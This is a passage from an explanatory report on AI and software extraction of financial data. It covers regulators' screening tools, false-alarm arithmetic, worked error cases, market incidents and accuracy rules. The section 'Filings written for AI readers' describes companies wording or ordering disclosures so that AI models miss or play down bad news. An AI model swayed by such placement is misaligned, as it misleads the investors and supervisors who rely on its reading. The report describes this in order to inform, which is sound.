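The random forest has a similar gap, because its financial inputs were the company's historical data, not the numbers that analysts received from the assistant. If the assistant gave busy analysts wrong figures that they had no time to check, their forecasts would get worse and the random forest's would not, which is the pattern in the study. Reports published soon after the company's results were no worse than later ones, but this is only weak evidence against careless checking, because a late report can also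 contain an unchecked figure.

Researchers could use the reports they already have to test whether extraction tools affect the number of errors in analysts' reports. Analysts usually print several years of past revenue and earnings beside their forecasts. Software could compare those figures with the companies' XBRL data, exclude differences caused by a vendor's definitions, and count the remaining errors before and after each tool's launch.

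## How regulators use automated extraction

A securities regulator receives filings from every listed company and has to decide which ones its staff will read closely. The SEC receives more than 4,500 filings a day on over 400 forms, according to *AI-Ready Data at Scale*, an undated set of slides by SEC staff member Austin Gerig. That is over a million filings a year, though many contain no financial statements.

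Software can check this data as it arrives, answer staff questions about it, or pick out companies that look unusual. The table covers tools whose inputs and outputs officials have described. The last two descriptions come from Björn Fastabend, who heads the unit that collects and processes XBRL filings at BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor. None of the descriptions includes an accuracy figure.

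| Tool | Input | Output | Who acts on it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC validation rules | Tagged data in a new filing | Error message or warning | The company that filed | Running |
| SEC comment summaries | Public letters about proposed rules | Summaries | Staff who write the rules | In development, May 2026 |
| SEC semantic layer | The agency's internal databases | Shared definitions of the data | Staff and their AI tools | In development, May 2026 |
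| Fastabend's chat tool | XBRL data and the taxonomy | Answers to plain-language questions | A supervisor | Private prototype |
| Fastabend's automatic analysis | Every new XBRL report | Outliers, with explanations | A supervisor | Proposal |

### The SEC's tools

The validation rules use ordinary code and target impossible values. XBRL US (2026), summarising a forum in which the SEC took part, gives the example of a small company that reports a trillion-dollar public float (the market value of the shares that outside investors hold).

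Less extreme mistakes are harder to catch. If Brackwater's float were $30 million and its preparer applied the thousands scale twice, the file would show $30 billion, which is normal for a large company. A rule with one upper limit for all companies would accept it. To catch the error, the rule would have to compare the float with another figure for Brackwater, such as its sales or last year's float.

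The SEC has more than 250 structured datasets, totaling about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. The same figure might appear as "sales" in thousands in one table and as "rev" in dollars in another. A semantic layer records what each field means and how the tables relate, so that a person or an LLM can combine them correctly.

Gerig's slides include a design for using such a layer. A staff member asks a question in plain language, and a retrieval agent looks up the relevant table descriptions and definitions. An LLM uses these to query the data, and the software draws a chart. As with other database tools, the LLM can still choose the wrong field.

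Gerig shows a team of four AI agents for handling comment letters that act as researcher, report writer, supervisor and reviewer. These letters contain the public's views on proposed rules, unlike the letters that SEC staff send to companies about their disclosures. A summary could omit an objection that only one commenter raised.

Disclosure review is the regulatory use closest to financial extraction, and it has the least public detail. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* (2026), the text of a speech on 4 March, chairman Paul Atkins lists what the SEC wants from the AI Task Force it created in August 2025, including tools to review disclosures faster, choose firms for examination and detect fraud. Atkins does not explain what the review software extracts, which parts of a filing it reads or how often it makes mistakes.

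The SEC reported 60 internal uses of AI in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2026). None of its four examples involves reading company accounts. They are comparing forms that request access to the filing system, processing comment letters, tracing digital-asset transactions and querying crypto market data.

The public list may be incomplete, however. Valerie Szczepanik, the SEC's chief AI officer, writes in *OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan* (2025) that the agency's divisions can propose withholding a use from publication where disclosure would conflict with the law or government policy. A regulator also has a practical reason to keep a screening tool private, because a company that knew the tool's thresholds could adjust its figures to stay below them.

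Her plan also describes a difficulty with measuring accuracy. SEC staff use several LLMs in secure environments, many of them through outside vendors, and the agency may have no access to the code or weights of commercial systems. If a vendor updates a model, staff may be unable to find out why its answers changed. They could still detect the change by testing the model on the same filings, with known answers, before and after each update. The SEC was still drafting its AI risk framework when Szczepanik wrote the plan in September 2025.

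Recent SEC documents on AI can be hard to find because the agency now uses the Trump administration's term, "super intelligence". It used that term when it scheduled a roundtable on machine-understandable data for 9 November 2026, as Alois reports in *SEC And AI* (2026).

The SEC's plans for AI conflict with its proposal to reduce tagging. At the May forum, regulators argued that AI needs structured data to be accurate. If the SEC exempts the smallest companies from XBRL, staff who want to screen them by computer will have to extract the figures from HTML, which produced more errors than XBRL in the test on 5,000 annual reports.

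### Atkins on enforcement

In the same speech, Atkins said that the SEC cannot bring an enforcement action solely because an algorithm detected possible misconduct. He also said that due process requires people to take part at every stage of the agency's risk assessment. He argued that an algorithm can find an anomaly but cannot weigh credibility or judge intent, "at least not today or for the foreseeable future".

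Atkins spoke for himself as chairman and noted that the other commissioners might not share his views. His statement is therefore weaker than a rule, and a later chairman could take a different position.

The principle protects a company from a penalty based only on a software error, provided the investigator checks the filing and not just the extracted figures. It does much less for investors when the software overlooks a problem, because staff may never open that company's filing.

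### Fastabend's proposals for supervisors

Fastabend set out his ideas in five articles for XBRL International between May 2025 and October 2026. He writes in his own name, and the articles do not describe a BaFin system. He sits on the board of XBRL International, so he has an interest in the format's success.

*Steps to a New Reality* (Fastabend, 2025) recommends using AI to look for patterns and conventional business intelligence (BI) software to verify them, since BI tools run fixed queries and always return the same result from the same data. Both systems would use a single database containing the filings and the taxonomy. A supervisor might ask the AI which insurers look unusual this quarter, then confirm the figures with a BI query before deciding what to do. XBRL International (2025) notes that supervisors without technical training could do this kind of analysis if they could ask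 questions in plain language.

In *When AI Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026), Fastabend describes a prototype he built on weekends using three years of public SEC data for 100 large companies. He asked it five times which companies had higher revenue but lower net income in 2024, and got five different answers. Every figure in the answers was in the database, but the LLM kept choosing different revenue tags, of which the US taxonomy has about 80.

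Whether a company belongs on the list can depend on which tag the LLM uses. Brackwater's net sales rose from $45.9 million in 2024 to $48.25 million in 2025. Suppose its profit fell, and its total revenue, which includes warehouse rent, fell from $48.9 million to $48.61 million because it lost a tenant. Brackwater would then be on the list if the LLM used net sales, but not if it used total revenue.

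To fix this, Fastabend added code that picks the most suitable tag for each question, and the prototype then gave the same answer each time. He does not promise that the answers are correct, because he has no background in finance and the code could consistently pick the wrong tag.

A BI check might not catch this mistake either. It would confirm that Brackwater reported net sales of $48.25 million, but the user would still have to know whether net sales was the right measure. One remedy is to show the chosen tag beside each answer, so that a supervisor who knows accounting can object if the tag is wrong.

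The fifth article, XBRL International's *AI on autopilot* (2026), describes a system that would analyse every filing on arrival, without waiting for a question. Machine learning would find figures that are statistically unusual compared with those of similar companies, and an LLM would use the taxonomy to explain why they matter. Even supervisors who avoid new tools would get the results. Fastabend argues that the technology already exists.

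He expects the LLM to produce some false findings and suggests using a second "fact-check AI" to catch them. Gun's experiments on loan covenants suggest this has limits, because models from different developers often made the same mistakes. If a company tagged a figure incorrectly and both models read only the tagged data, the second would probably confirm the first one's finding. It would be more likely to catch the wrong tag if it also read the printed report.

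Fastabend also wants a traceable record of every step behind a finding that leads to regulatory action. For Hollin Pumps, this might include the filing, the tags, the comparison companies, the model version, the BI result and the name of the official who made the decision. If Hollin disputed the finding, BaFin could then trace any error to Hollin's tags, the choice of comparison companies or the model's explanation.

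He recommends starting with small pilots, such as a search for anomalies in high-risk sectors, while keeping existing methods in use. A regulator could then roughly estimate how much the AI misses by counting the problems that only the existing methods found.

The UK's Financial Reporting Council runs software on tagged reports from across the market and publishes the common errors so that companies can correct them. A false alarm therefore does less harm than it would in an investigation.

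### False alarms and missed problems

A false alarm takes up a supervisor's staff time, and the company may have to spend time and legal fees if the supervisor asks for an explanation. A missed problem can cost investors far more, for example if a company continues to overstate its profits for another two years. Supervisors find out about a false alarm when someone reviews it, but they may not learn of a missed problem until the company collapses, if ever.

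In Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* (2026), three consultants at Cornerstone Research warn that false alarms could overwhelm the SEC's investigators and that missed cases could create a false sense of security. They think the most immediate use for generative AI is in the SEC's tips system, which receives over 45,000 leads a year.

Serious problems are rare, so even an accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a supervisor receives 10,000 annual reports, of which 100 (1%) contain a serious problem. A tool flags 90% of the reports with a problem and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It therefore flags 90 real problems and 495 sound reports (5% of 9,900), and only 90 of its 585 flags, or 15%, are real. In general,

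share of flags that are real = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

where *b* is the share of reports with a problem (the base rate), *s* is the share of those that the tool flags, and *f* is the share of sound reports that it flags.

The tool is still useful because staff review 585 reports instead of 10,000. A larger share of its flags is also correct when problems are more common. If 13% of the reports had a problem, which is the share of companies that European regulators acted on in their 2025 tagging checks, 73% of its flags would be correct. This supports Fastabend's suggestion to start with high-risk sectors.

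Adding a second AI model to fact-check the first reduces false alarms but also discards some real problems. The table assumes that the second model keeps 90% of the real problems and rejects 80% of the false alarms, and that staff spend three hours on each remaining flag. In the last row, the second model repeats the first one's mistake in 200 of the 495 false alarms and rejects 80% of the other 295.

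| | Real problems flagged | False alarms | Real problems missed | Flags that are real | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 90 | 495 | 10 | 15% | 1,755 |
| Second model, independent errors | 81 | 99 | 19 | 45% | 540 |
| Second model, some shared errors | 81 | 259 | 19 | 24% | 1,020 |

If the models' errors are independent, the second model saves 1,215 hours but misses nine more problems, which is 135 hours saved per extra miss. If they share errors, it saves only about 82 hours per extra miss. A supervisor who would spend 100 hours to find one more serious problem should therefore use the second model when errors are independent but not when they are shared. The second model could also rank the flags without deleting any, so that staff review the most likely problems first.

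Extraction errors can cause both kinds of mistake. In the first section's example, 99% accuracy per field left at least one wrong value in about 26% of reports. If a tenth of the reports with errors look suspicious as a result, extraction errors alone would produce about 257 false alarms among the 9,900 sound reports. Reviewers could clear many of these quickly by checking the original filings.

Extraction errors that hide a loss are harder to find than those that cause a false flag. If a sign error turns Brackwater's net loss into a profit, a tool that looks for losses will not flag the company. A supervisor who reviews only flagged reports will therefore correct errors that make companies look worse but miss those that make them look better.

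A small random sample of the unflagged reports would rarely help. In the example with one model, a sample of 300 has about a 27% chance of including at least one of the 10 missed problems. Supervisors could learn more by running the tool on old filings from companies they later took action against and counting how many it flags. That test would still leave out problems that nobody discovered.

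## Incidents, and how an extraction error reaches a decision

Investors, lenders and supervisors usually act on a ratio or valuation calculated from extracted figures rather than on a single figure, so the harm from an extraction error depends on the calculation and on whether a later check catches the error.

### One wrong ratio

Ostrey Freight, an invented company, ended 2025 with net debt (borrowings minus cash) of $1,200 million. Its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) were $400 million, up from $300 million in 2024. Lenders divide net debt by EBITDA to see how heavily a company has borrowed. Ostrey's ratio is 1,200 / 400 = 3.0, and its bank loan sets a limit of 3.5.

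The table shows what happens if extraction software takes EBITDA from the 2024 column or reads $400 million as $400 thousand. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Correct | Last year's profit | Thousands for millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | 400 | 300 | 0.4 |
| Net debt / EBITDA | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3,000 |
| Loan limit of 3.5 | Met | Apparently breached | Apparently breached |
| Passes a rule that allows ratios from 0 to 15 | Yes | Yes | No |
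| Estimated value of the shares | 2,000 | 1,200 | −1,197 |

The scale error is far larger, but it would probably do less damage. Any sensible range check would stop a ratio of 3,000, and an analyst who saw a negative share value would look for the cause. A ratio of 4.0 is ordinary for a company with a lot of debt, so no one would have a reason to open the report.

Comparing the ratio with last year's could make things worse. If Ostrey had net debt of $1,150 million at the end of 2024, its ratio then was about 3.8. A rule that flags changes of more than 20% would accept the wrong 4.0 and flag the correct 3.0. A better check would flag any EBITDA figure that exactly equals the previous year's.

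If the software misread both net debt and EBITDA as being in thousands, the ratio would still be 3.0, and the mistake would show up only in the share value, which would be $2 million instead of $2,000 million.

### From the ratio to a decision

If a fund manager screens for companies with a ratio of 3.5 or less, the wrong ratio removes Ostrey from the list, and the manager never reads its report. If an error had instead put a weak company on the list, an analyst would probably have found the error while studying the company. Errors that make companies look worse are therefore more likely to go unnoticed in an investor's screen. When a supervisor screens for risky companies, errors that make companies look better are more likely to go unnoticed.

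The share values in the table come from a common shortcut. The analyst values the whole business at eight times EBITDA and subtracts net debt. Using last year's profit cuts EBITDA by 25% but the share value by 40%, because the debt stays the same while the value of the business falls. In general,

percentage error in share value = percentage error in EBITDA × (business value / share value),

which here is 25% × (3,200 / 2,000) = 40%. The same extraction error therefore does more harm to the valuation of a company with more debt. If Ostrey has 100 million shares trading at $16, the correct figures value them at $20 and suggest buying, while the wrong ones value them at $12 and suggest selling. An analyst with many companies to cover has less time to find the mistake, and Xue and colleagues saw forecast accuracy fall mostly among analysts with heavy workloads.

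A bank that had already lent to Ostrey would probably catch the error. Loan agreements usually set their own definition of EBITDA and require the borrower to send its calculation, so the bank would compare the extracted figure with the borrower's before declaring a breach. The risk is greater when nobody contacts the company, for example when a bank uses extracted data to choose which businesses to offer loans or to update risk ratings automatically.

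The reverse case may be the most expensive. Suppose Ostrey's EBITDA had fallen from $400 million to $300 million, and the software again used the previous year's figure. The true ratio would be 4.0, but the bank and any supervisor using the same data would see 3.0 and get no warning.

Researchers have a similar problem with whole datasets. In Gun's tests on economic shocks, changing the extraction rules reversed the sign of a regression result.

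### Earnings forecasts made from correct figures

A model given the right figures may still rely on the wrong ones. In *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, Li, Shen, Tu and Zhou studied this by giving GPT-4 Turbo 7,114 earnings releases from 1,000 randomly chosen companies. The releases covered about a year on each side of April 2023, when the model's training data ended. For each release, the model picked the three sentences and three financial measures it rated most useful, then forecast earnings per share a year ahead.

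The researchers counted how many of the model's three measures matched the three that professional analysts mainly forecast for the same company. The average forecast error was 11.7% of the share price with no matches and 6.1% with three. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of matches was associated with a 16.8% lower forecast error.

Much of that link probably reflects differences between the companies rather than the model's choices. Larger companies with more analysts had more matches and smaller forecast errors. After the researchers adjusted for company size, analyst coverage and the wording of the release, the 16.8% fell to 5.6%. They do not claim that picking better measures causes better forecasts.

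The researchers gave the model ready-made balance sheet and income statement figures, so the study does not measure errors in extracting data from tables. The results show that correct inputs do not guarantee a useful forecast. The model's forecasts implied the right direction of earnings only 49.3% of the time, against 71.1% for analysts. The effect of a wrong input may also depend on which measures the model chooses. GPT-4 Turbo used a leverage ratio, which compares a company's debt with its resources, in about a third of the releases, so an error in the debt figure would probably matter more in those forecasts.

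The model's own confidence would give users only limited help. It was higher when the model chose the same measures as analysts, but it did not fall for releases published after the training data ended, even though the forecasts got worse. Li and colleagues combined confidence, agreement with analysts' choices, and qualities of the chosen sentences into a reliability score from 0 to 7. The average error fell from about 13% of the share price at the lowest scores to 3% at the highest. The full score cannot be calculated for a small company that no analyst covers, because it depends on analysts' choices.

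People may also trust a model too much. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, in which people often relied on AI advice even when it contradicted human judgement.

### Documented incidents

Few public cases exist in which an LLM misread a company report and someone lost money as a result. Firms have little reason to publicise such mistakes, and a plausible error may never be discovered. The best-documented incidents began with people rather than LLMs, but they show how quickly a wrong number can affect prices.

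The ride-hailing company Lyft made the mistake itself. On 13 February 2024, after the stock market closed, it forecast that its adjusted EBITDA margin would rise by about 500 basis points (five percentage points) in 2024. Lyft (2024) then issued a replacement release with the correct figure of 50 basis points (half a percentage point).

Lyft's shares jumped as much as 67% in after-hours trading after its earnings release forecast a margin gain of 500 basis points instead of 50, which a spokesperson blamed on a clerical error, according to Bloomberg's *Lyft Corrects Earnings Margin Gain to 50 Basis Points From 500* (2024). Euronews' *Lyft shares rocket 62% over a typo in the company's earnings release* (2024) attributes the buying partly to automated trading programs. An analyst questioned the forecast on the earnings call, and the chief financial officer, Erin Brewer, corrected it, according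 to Fortune (2024).

A program that read 500 from the release extracted the figure correctly, so a more accurate model would not have helped. Good results also explain part of the jump, because CFO Dive reports that the shares still rose 35% the next day, when investors knew about the error.

The misprint of 500 basis points was more plausible than it looks in hindsight, because Lyft's margin had risen by about 510 basis points the year before, from −3.5% of gross bookings (the total value of customers' transactions) in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023. The misprint would therefore have passed a check against the previous year's change.

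An increase of 500 basis points did not fit Lyft's other forecast in the same release, a margin of about 1.4% to 1.5% for the first quarter of 2024. The increase would have taken the full-year margin to 6.6%, so the other three quarters would have had to average about 8%. Software could run that check within seconds, but only if it extracted both forecasts and had a rule linking them. XBRL validation rules would not have helped, because the forecast was an untagged sentence in a press release.

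CFO Dive made its own decimal error when it covered the story, describing the corrected 50 basis points as ".05%" instead of 0.5%.

Users can also attach the right information to the wrong company. In 2023, shares in the technology company CDW briefly fell as much as 96%, to $7, before the market opened. *NYSE to bust erroneous CDW Corp trades as shares briefly dive 96%* (Singh, Reuters) gives no confirmed cause, but reports that some traders thought investors had confused CDW's ticker with that of CaliberCos, a newly listed asset manager. The exchange said it would cancel trades made at or below $162.85 during a 22-minute period, and the price soon recovered. Extraction software that looks up companies by ticker could make the same mistake, and the wrong company's accounts would be harder to notice than a share price of $7.

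### Surveys of AI errors that reached clients or boards

Surveys suggest that errors get through far more often than public incidents imply. The four surveys below all come from companies that sell software for handling financial data and benefit if customers worry about errors.

| Company and date | What it sells | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macabacus, September 2026 | Microsoft 365 software for finance teams | Its own users | 62% believe an AI error reached a client or internal decision-maker in the past year |
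| Workiva, August 2026 | Financial reporting software | 2,272 professionals, including 847 top executives | 26% of executives say internal audits found AI errors that had reached outsiders or the board |
| OneStream, May 2026 | Finance software | Executives | 47% made a material decision on inaccurate, incomplete or outdated financial data in the past year |
| Parseur, December 2025 | Data extraction software | US business leaders | 69% find errors in data taken from documents at least sometimes |

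*Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports on the Macabacus survey, but its headline overstates the result. The survey asked individuals what they believed, and it also counted errors that reached only colleagues. Many of the 62% chose an answer along the lines of "probably, but no one noticed". Randall gives their share as 46%, which could mean 46% of all respondents or 46% of the 62%. The share of all respondents who were surer that an error had got through is 16% on the first reading and 33% on the second.

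Macabacus also found that senior staff trusted the results less than the junior staff who produce most of them. AI had made 43% of analysts and associates more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of vice presidents, directors and managing directors. Eighty-five per cent of respondents spent at least half an hour checking AI-generated work before it went to a client.

Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) is firmer evidence because it refers to errors found in audits. However, a company that found one error in a thousand documents counts the same as one that found errors in half of them, and a company that never audits its AI output reports none. Workiva also polled 367 institutional investors, and 47% said they actively look for AI errors in disclosures, according to FM magazine.

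The other two surveys measure different things. OneStream's 47%, which Albany CEO's *Companies Are Scaling AI on Data They Don't Trust, New Study Finds* (2026) reports, covers all bad financial data, whether or not AI was involved. Parseur's survey is the closest to extraction, but Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* describes respondents who found errors in their data, not errors that influenced a decision.

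An IT Brief New Zealand article about the Workiva survey said that audits had detected the AI mistakes "before they reached" external audiences or board members, but Workiva had reported the opposite. The article gave the correct figure, 26%, so software that compared only the figures in the two texts would have found no error.

### Filings written for AI readers

A company can also influence what software extracts without printing a wrong number. According to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026), some companies draft their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down information that executives would rather not highlight. The article does not name them or estimate how many there are.

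Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, told Bloomberg Government about an exercise in which students try to get a more favourable response from an AI model by moving paragraphs and sections of a disclosure without changing its content. This works partly because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the bias.

Li and colleagues' results also suggest that a sentence's position affects whether a model picks it, although they did not study deliberate manipulation. GPT-4 Turbo was about 11 percentage points less likely to pick a sentence at the end of an earnings release than a similar one at the start. It was 18 points more likely to pick forward-looking guidance than other sentences. Investors tend to notice what comes first, so companies had reasons to put good news at the top even before anyone used AI.

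Paragraph order should matter less when the software uses a direct question for each important item, an approach that worked better than general notes in Liu and Liu's experiment. Tagged figures are even safer, because a program can find a tag wherever it appears in the filing. Most of MD&A and the risk factors lack this protection, and these are the sections where a company has the most freedom over wording.

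Levy argues that the SEC should pay more attention to how managers might bias disclosures for AI readers. The agency currently focuses on shortening filings. A shorter risk section would leave fewer places to bury a warning, but it might also omit the warning.

### Mistakes that many users share

An error in a vendor's database can reach every customer at once. In 2017, a data glitch made several large Nasdaq companies appear to have the same share price, $123.47, on websites including Google Finance, Yahoo Finance and Bloomberg. Apple seemed to have fallen by more than 14% and Microsoft to have risen by 79%, according to Rana's *Apple shares temporarily fall 14% after trading glitch hits Nasdaq stocks*. Comparing these sites would not have revealed the error, because they all showed the same wrong prices, but it was obvious because different companies had identical prices.

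A shared extraction error could be much harder to notice. Suppose 20 analysts cover Ostrey, and each has a 5% chance of using last year's EBITDA of $300 million instead of $400 million. If they extract the figure separately and their errors are independent, at least half of them will be wrong only about once in 90 million cases, so the error will almost never affect the median forecast, which investors often use as a benchmark. If all 20 take the figure from one vendor with the same 5% chance of error, they will all be wrong one time in 20.

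Each analyst is wrong equally often in both situations, so tests of individual accuracy would not show the difference. In the second, an analyst who reads the filing and uses $400 million will disagree with everyone else and may assume the mistake is their own.

A false headline in April 2025, which claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs, shows how repetition can look like confirmation. Sherwood News traces it to misquotes of Trump's adviser Kevin Hassett on X. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* gives the sequence. An anonymous account with 692 followers posted the claim at 10:11 am. A CNBC presenter read it out at about 10:15 while staff were still trying to find the source, and by 10:18 an employee who wrongly believed it was confirmed had put it on screen. Reuters distributed it at 10:20, citing CNBC.

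Michigan Public (2025) and Sherwood News describe how traders and programs that respond to headlines bought shares before the White House denied the report. People and news organisations made the mistake, and no company filing was involved. But a system that accepted a claim because CNBC and Reuters both carried it would have treated one error as two independent reports. The same problem arises in financial data when two vendors copy a figure from the same source.

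A research platform built on one LLM could also push all its clients towards the same view. When Lee and colleagues had different models summarise the same disclosures, some tended to make companies look worse and others better. Merging summaries from two models reduced the share of changed outlooks on quarterly reports from 31.5% to 25.6%. An AI agent that compared two summaries with the original text and chose between them cut it to 19.5%. Prompting one model to keep caveats and comparisons did almost as well, at 21.2%.

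An advantage of shared data is that more users might report an error, which the vendor can then correct for everyone. That works better for an erroneous price of $123.47 than for an EBITDA figure that is a year out of date. An independent check requires a source that does not depend on the same extraction, such as the company's filing. Comparing the vendor's number with the company's XBRL data would expose a misreading by the vendor, but not a wrong tag that the vendor had copied.

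## What rules and standards require on accuracy and audit trails

Anyone checking an extracted figure against the company's filing needs to know which filing and page it came from. Regulators mostly ask for such records in general terms. None of the main rules for US brokers, investment advisers, banks, auditors or listed companies sets a minimum accuracy for extracted data. These rules require reasonable care, supervision and record-keeping, so each firm has to decide what error rate it could defend.

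### Brokers

Most sell-side analysts in the US work for firms that FINRA supervises. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, lists "Summarization and Information Extraction" as the top use of generative AI among those firms. The law firm Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) identifies a dozen uses that were not in FINRA's previous annual report. One of them, converting unstructured data into standard formats, is also a form of information extraction.

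FINRA applies the same rules whatever technology a firm uses. Rule 3110 requires a firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system "tailored to its business". Rule 2241, on research reports, comes closest to an accuracy requirement for analysts. It requires procedures reasonably designed to ensure that the purported facts in a firm's research are "based on reliable information". A profit figure taken from the wrong year would be a purported fact, but the rule applies to the firm's procedures, so one wrong number is not necessarily a breach.

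FINRA also suggests controls that firms "may want to consider" for AI tools. These include testing the tools for accuracy and reliability, storing prompts and outputs, tracking "which model version was used and when", and having people regularly check the outputs for errors. FINRA does not set a passing score for the tests.

Summaries can make FINRA's suggestions sound stricter than they are. Debevoise writes that firms which build AI into their supervisory systems should ensure that their policies address the model's accuracy, but FINRA says only that the policies "may consider" it. FINRA's sentence also concerns AI that a firm uses to supervise its staff, which would not normally include an analyst's extraction tool.

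FINRA defines a hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. The definition covers fabricated values as well as real figures with the wrong scale or from the wrong year, so a firm that tests only for invented numbers would miss errors of scale and year.

### Investment advisers

Investment advisers owe their clients a duty of care under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. In its 2019 interpretation of that duty, the SEC expects advisers to investigate an investment well enough not to rely on "materially inaccurate or incomplete information". The SEC uses the word "materially" instead of a numerical threshold. Brackwater's concept error would rarely matter to a client, but the wrong EBITDA for Ostrey Freight turned a "buy" into a "sell". If an adviser had acted on that figure, whether they breached the duty would depend largely on what they had done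 to check it.

SEC Rule 204-2 requires investment advisers to keep most records for five years, including written communications about their recommendations. It does not list prompts, model versions or the page a number came from, so an adviser could keep every email to a client and still be unable to trace a figure in one of them to its source.

SEC examiners seem more likely to ask about other aspects of AI than extraction accuracy. Based on the SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026), a staff document with no legal force, Hoyle (2026), who works for a compliance software company, expected examiners to check whether firms' marketing claims about AI were accurate and whether firms followed their written policies. Hunter's *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026) reports that the emphasis has since moved towards protection from AI-enabled threats such as deepfakes.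 InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026) reports that examiners are asking how firms train and supervise staff who use AI. An adviser could answer all of these questions without measuring its extraction errors.

### Banks

For 15 years, US banks managed the risks of their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April with the two other main federal bank regulators, replaced it. Under the new guidance, generative and agentic AI models are "not within the scope of this guidance" because they are new and changing quickly. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. It therefore does not directly cover LLMs that extract figures or rule-based text-search programs.

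The figures they produce can still fall under the guidance when a bank feeds them into a conventional credit model. The regulators treat the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk and expect testing to assess it. Their principles also apply to third-party products, including vendor data. A bank that buys Ostrey's EBITDA from a vendor and uses it to estimate the chance of default should understand how accurate that data is. The bank may not receive the vendor's code or methods, so it would probably have to compare a sample of the vendor's figures with the filings.

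The guidance refers to performance thresholds but leaves banks to set them. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates national banks, adopted the same guidance and said it planned to ask the industry about generative AI. In November the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework that its examiners may use for such systems, which it now calls "super intelligence". The framework bases the strength of controls on what happens if a system fails, not on how advanced the system is. A simple program that can make payments may need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. By the same reasoning, an extraction tool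 that fills an analyst's spreadsheet would need less control than the same tool connected to automatic credit limits.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no new requirements. A bank may consider data lineage (where data came from and how it changed) and system logs. It may also monitor average performance and rare failures that could cause serious harm. Monitoring both suits extraction, since a tool can be 99% accurate on average and still get most complex reports partly wrong.

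State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use.

### Auditors

Auditors use extraction software to read contracts, invoices and the company's own records. Under AS 1105, the US standard on audit evidence, an auditor who relies on information from the company must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them. The information must also be "sufficiently precise and detailed" for the audit.

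In 2024, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets US audit standards, added rules on technology-assisted analysis that apply to financial years starting on or after 15 December 2025. When a company gives its auditor electronic information it received from outside, such as customers' orders, the auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it. If software picks out unusual items for the auditor to investigate, the auditor must consider whether they indicate a misstatement or a weak control. The rules set no error limit for the software.

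The documentation standard, AS 1215, comes close to defining an audit trail. The file must allow "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the work and its results. It must also record who did the work, who reviewed it and when, and the firm must keep it for seven years. A spreadsheet of extracted lease payments with no link to the leases would be hard to defend under this standard.

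International standards are similar. ISA 500 requires auditors to evaluate whether company information is sufficiently reliable for their purposes, and ISA 230 calls for documentation that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit could understand. In June 2025, the UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on documenting AI tools in audits, with a worked example.

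### Companies that file reports

A company remains responsible for its figures whether an accountant or an LLM prepared them. US law requires its books to reflect transactions accurately "in reasonable detail", and its chief executive and finance chief to certify that its financial reports contain no untrue statement of a material fact. The closest thing to a numerical threshold is the rule of thumb that misstatements under 5% are immaterial. SEC staff rejected exclusive reliance on it in 1999, because a small error can turn a loss into a profit or hide a breach of a loan condition.

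SEC accounting staff have so far preferred asking questions to writing detailed AI rules. In *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*, Ho reports on a June 2026 talk by Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant. Dusza thought the technology was changing too fast for anything "prescriptive or definitive" and expected to issue reminders in the following months. Until then, companies could use existing internal control frameworks.

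Dusza asked whether managers know which AI tools their outside service providers use, and what assurance they get about those tools. He also asked how companies can rely on the large amounts of data that AI uses, and whether they update their risk assessments often enough now that employees at all levels can build their own tools. A finance department could have good controls over its main accounting system while one employee extracts lease terms with a chatbot that the department has no record of.

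Another SEC accounting official, Anita Doutt, called the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps a key safeguard, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025). EY (2026) adds in a conference report that SEC staff want companies to have a governance structure with enough expertise to set AI policies.

XBRL tags have weaker safeguards than the printed accounts. US companies are liable for their tagged data, but the executives' certification does not cover it and auditors do not have to check it. In the EU, auditors give an opinion on whether the report follows the tagging rules.

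### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals, but not software that reads the accounts of listed companies, so the duties do not apply to most of the tools described so far. They could apply if a lender used the same software to read a sole trader's accounts and score that person for a loan.

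Even then, the Act would require a high-risk system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" without setting a number. The system's instructions would have to state its accuracy levels and how the provider measured them, and the system would have to be able to log events automatically. A lender would get more information about errors under these rules than a vendor of company data is required to provide.

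### What an auditable record must hold

The rules and suggestions above and the known kinds of extraction error point to eight things a record should contain. Such a record needs more than the Hollin Pumps storage record shown earlier, because it also has to explain changes, blanks and human decisions.

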